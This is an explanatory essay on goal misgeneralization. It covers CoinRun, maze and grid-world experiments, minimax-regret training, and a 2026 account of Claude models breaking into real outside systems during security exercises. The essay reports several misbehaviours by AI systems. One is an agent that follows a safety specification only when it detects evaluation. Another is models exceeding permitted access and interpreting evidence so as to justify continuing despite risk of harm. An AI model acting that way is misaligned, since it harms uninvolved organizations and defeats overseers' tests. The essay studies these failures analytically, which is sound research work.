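These bounds should be read as forecasts only with caution, because they include every model that fits the data, however contrived, and treat none as more likely than another. A person who had seen the medical records might reasonably bet on drug B, and a trained network might well generalize in the same way. To turn such a bet into a prediction, an observer needs probabilities over the possible models. Bellot and colleagues point to work from 2024 in which Yoshua Bengio and others derive probabilistic bounds on harm. But the probabilities would have to reflect which models training tends to produce, and a regret figure contains no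 information about that. Researchers who think networks tend to learn simple explanations can therefore predict much more than these theorems allow, if they are right about what counts as simple for a network.

Watching an agent for longer often won't show how much of its poor performance comes from its planner and how much from its world model. Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's loss into the part that would remain if its planner had a perfect world model and the part due to errors in the model it actually used. They construct a family of two-step environments in which the total loss is always the same but the division ranges from all of one to all of the other. The agent's recorded behaviour and results are identical in all of these environments. No method of estimating the planner's share from those records can guarantee an average error of less than half the total loss, and always guessing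 the midpoint already guarantees an error no larger than that.

The agent's model may even be exactly right about everything the agent does, because the environments differ only in the results of actions it never tries. If the fetching robot always takes the stairs, its records don't show whether the lift would have been faster. Sending it up in the lift would provide the missing information.

Tests also need to cover the right conditions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that follows a safety specification whenever some signal of evaluation is present and pursues a different objective otherwise. For the fetching robot, the signal might be an engineer with a clipboard. As long as every test includes the signal, this agent takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as one that always follows the specification, so more tests of the same kind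 would not distinguish them. An evaluator would have to observe the robot when the signal was absent or examine how it chooses its actions.

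## When a trained policy fails elsewhere, has it lost control or kept control toward the wrong target?

A policy that does badly in new conditions may have lost control, or it may have kept control toward the wrong target. Simple controllers show the difference clearly because we can inspect everything inside them.

In the earlier cruise control example, the integrator exactly offsets the constant pull of an even hill. If the hill instead gets steadily steeper, so that the pull grows at a rate r, the engine's force must also grow at the rate r to hold any steady speed. The integrator raises the force at a rate of k times the current error, where k is the *integral gain*. The two rates match only when the error is r/k, so the car settles at r/k below the set speed. For example, if the pull grows by 30 newtons per second, and the integrator adds 60 newtons per second for each km/h of error,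 the car goes 0.5 km/h too slowly.

By the internal model principle, a single integrator models only constant disturbances, and that model fails here because the force grows steadily. The target is still the speed the driver set. Adding a second integrator, which models a steadily growing force, would remove the error without changing the target.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, but its sensor sits beside the heater, which warms the sensor by 3 degrees for every 2 degrees it warms the room. When it is 5°C outside, the heater has to warm the sensor by 15 degrees, which warms the room by only 10, so the room settles at 15°C. At −10°C outside, the room settles at 10°C. The sensor reads 20°C both times, so the thermostat has kept control, but of the temperature at the sensor rather than in the room. An engineer who tested it on a 17°C day might not notice anything wrong, because the room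 would reach 19°C.

Both devices hold something steady, so we have to vary the disturbance to identify the target. If the hill steepens twice as fast, the car settles 1 km/h below the set speed instead of 0.5, so the lower speed was never its target. In colder weather the room gets colder but the sensor still reads 20°C, so the target is the sensor reading.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on this distinction in trained networks. It separates *capability failures*, in which an agent does nothing sensible in new conditions, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than its training reward.

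Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end, even though the training levels had varied endlessly in other ways. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably.

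A maze variant tested whether an agent had learned a target's color or its shape. In training, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was correct in both experiments, but it didn't determine which of two features defined the target.

To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it was heading for some location and one in which it was following a fixed rule with no destination. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the target's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, which is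 feasible for squares on a grid but quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement of a reward and broadened the examples. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the model can achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

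One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It received the penalties as part of its observations, so it had the information it needed to change course.

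In another of their games, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them during training. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. So an agent's own success can take it outside the conditions it trained in. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200.

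These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The experiments also do not reveal an internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Two readings of "coin"

The following argument connects the game to the 2025 theorem and does not appear in any of these papers. The theorem excludes irreversible deaths, so suppose two agents play a version of CoinRun in which falling into a pit sends the player back to the start. Both agents follow instructions, but one takes "coin" to mean the coin, and the other takes it to mean the right-hand end of the level.

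Suppose first that the coin is always at the right-hand end. Then the player touches it exactly when reaching the end, so any course of action satisfies both readings of an instruction or neither. The two agents can have the same policy on every goal, and if one meets the bound on the failure rate, so does the other.

The extraction procedure therefore can't distinguish the two agents. Suppose the last jump before the coin succeeds seven times in ten, and an experimenter offers both agents wagers on ten attempts, like those about the stockroom door. The second agent counts arrivals at the end instead of coins, but the counts are equal, so both agents switch their opening move at the same point and the procedure returns 0.7 for both. If someone then moves the coin to the middle of the level, the first agent stops for it while the second runs past.

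Suppose instead that the theorem's premise covers levels with the coin anywhere. If the best possible player gets a coin in the middle 90% of the time, and the second agent bumps into it by accident 27% of the time, the second agent's failure rate on that goal, relative to the best player, is 1 − 0.27/0.90 = 0.7. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the second agent if its premise sets any bound below 0.7. The wider premise excludes the misreading because it directly requires success on levels where the two readings differ.

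An agent with a complete world model could still pursue the wrong target. Suppose training includes levels with the coin anywhere, but the instructions call it "the yellow disc" and use the word "coin" only when it is at the right-hand end. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a limited set of wagers for each transition, and the experimenter can word them all with "yellow disc". An agent could win these wagers near-optimally, so that the proof's procedure recovers everything about how the game works, including what happens when the player touches a coin in the middle. The same agent could still go to the right-hand end when told to "get the coin", even if the coin is elsewhere.

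Even full coverage wouldn't exclude an ulterior motive, like that of the robot that fulfils requests only to stay in service.

### How often must the two readings differ?

Real training usually rewards good average performance, which can hide failures on rare cases, including those that separate the two readings. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two results about this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

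Suppose the intended goal and a proxy call for different behavior on a fraction α of training levels, and the return on each level is between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, it may accept this one when α ≤ ε. With α = ε = 0.01, the policy could pass training and then fall short by at least 0.9 in deployment, if pursuing the proxy lost at least 0.9 on every level there.

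The second result concerns *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary can choose only levels with the coin in the middle. A policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of the available levels. Like the 2025 theorem's premise, this condition limits the worst case, and it excludes the misreading for the same reason.

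In practice the adversary has to find the revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds. When training levels were sampled at random, about 10% had to be revealing before agents stopped pursuing the proxy in two of the worlds, and 1% was enough in the third. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2% in CoinRun, so there is no general threshold. Adversarial methods did better in most cases. The most flexible one worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, if it had exact figures for the best achievable score. When it had to estimate those scores from experience, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex world, where the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance and the estimates were biased.

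The method also needs a correct reward on the revealing levels. If the engineers never considered that the coin might not be at the end of the level, their reward may be wrong in those levels. An earlier paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a partial solution. Its agent continued to learn, without reward information, in levels with the coin elsewhere, and it generalized to the coin. This still depends on coverage because the agent had to encounter such levels, although nobody had to score them.

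### A false belief or a wrong aim?

An agent that runs past the coin may not have the goal of reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues suggest in their introduction that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might fail to recognize it elsewhere. Such an agent would have the right goal and a bad model of where coins can be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves, for a different setting, that agents with the same goal and training record can choose differently after a shift because their models differ.

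One CoinRun test shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so they concluded that it had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. Yet an agent that wanted the coin and believed that coins are always further to the right would have done the same. Letting the agent touch a coin in the middle of a level and checking whether it then looks for coins there in similar levels would help. If the agent can learn from this evidence, it should change its behaviour if it had a false belief about where coins are, but it has no reason to if it wants to reach the end.

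The network had no single consistent target. Besides the part that chooses actions, it had a *critic*, a part trained to estimate future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin didn't discernibly change it. But the agent moved past the wall, so a researcher who had inferred its goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

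### The incidents of 2026

Whether a failure comes from a model's beliefs or its aims became a practical question in 2026, when AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The company said at first that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation.

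METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then called for independent investigations of such incidents across the industry. METR wanted the investigations to establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and withdrew the earlier claim about belief. Anthropic acknowledged that it had drawn too strong a conclusion from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The assessment attributed the incidents to two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight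 and no coordination between models.

The evidence came partly from editing the record of an incident and rerunning the model from that point, which resembles changing the disturbance on a controller. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had written throughout that its surroundings were simulated. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence about those surroundings on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

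A false belief does not seem to be the whole explanation, because stronger evidence against it did not make the model stop more often. At the point where the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

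Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When shown a record confirming that the company was a real business, it still acted against the system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Its actions depended on whether it believed it had permission, and it had almost never checked that belief.

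These tests don't fully separate belief from aim, because the two can compensate for each other. Suppose a model continues as long as the probability of real harm, multiplied by the weight it gives to harm, is less than 1. A model with a weight of 10 and a probability of 0.05 continues, and so does one with a weight of 1.25 and a probability of 0.4, since both products are 0.5. Both stop if they become certain of the harm. But if new evidence raises both probabilities to 0.6, the first stops and the second doesn't. Mythos 5 behaved more like the second, if its written estimates were the ones that guided it. Anthropic has some doubts about this, because its tools for reading the network's internal activity gave weak indications that the model was less sure than it wrote.

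Biased reasoning also makes the distinction less clear. Evidence can correct a false belief that came from missing information. But if a model's aim of completing the task affects how it interprets evidence, that aim is helping to produce the false belief, and more evidence of the same kind may not help. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

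The incidents also resemble the two readings of "coin". Many training environments used simulated websites and applications, so a model that concluded "this is a simulation" was right, and the goals "complete the task" and "complete the task without harming outsiders" could lead to the same actions. Anthropic suggests that such training may have biased its models towards thinking they are in a simulation, but it did not find a definite cause. It also admits that it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

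Wider training coverage seems to have reduced biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some environments designed to teach appropriate limits out of the model's final training. Some of these, for example, set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting that it was impossible. A version trained with more such environments averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

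### Does a richer model make wrong-target failures more likely?

A policy needs some competence in new conditions to pursue any target there, so a better world model may turn failures from incompetence into competent pursuit of the wrong target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misreads its target in 10% of 1,000 new situations. If its world model lets it act competently in half of them, it fails from incompetence in 500 and pursues the wrong target in 50. If a better model makes it competent in 95%, failures from incompetence fall to 50, but wrong-target failures, which are more dangerous, rise to 95, even though total failures fall from 550 to 145.

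Keeping control toward the wrong target is more dangerous because a capable agent, like the one with the misleading partner, can reach much worse outcomes than one that gets stuck. Competence can also create the new conditions in which a policy fails. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. Once the agents became good at chopping, they cleared nearly all the trees, a situation they had seldom met when they were less skilled.

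The calculation assumes that the better model leaves the rate of misreading unchanged, which may well be false. A richer model can represent the coin separately from the end of the level, and it can eliminate failures that come from false beliefs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when agents propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them, better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because the agent evaluates its options more accurately and is less likely to favour a problematic target. This helps when the wrong target is out of reach, but it wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the agent can reach the right-hand end.

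How the agent acquired the richer model probably matters most. If the model came from training on more varied goals, some of those goals will also distinguish the intended target from its proxies. In the example, the better model reduces wrong-target failures overall if the rate of misreading falls from 10% to below about 5.3%. But if the model came from prediction alone, or from goals that never distinguish the target from its proxies, the agent becomes more competent and the misreading remains.

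Among the Claude models, the rate of severely harmful actions doesn't follow a simple trend with capability either. In simulated versions of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and 33% for the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1. These rates may be a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions on real systems, because the automated tester was trying to provoke them and the models were right whenever they concluded the setting was simulated.
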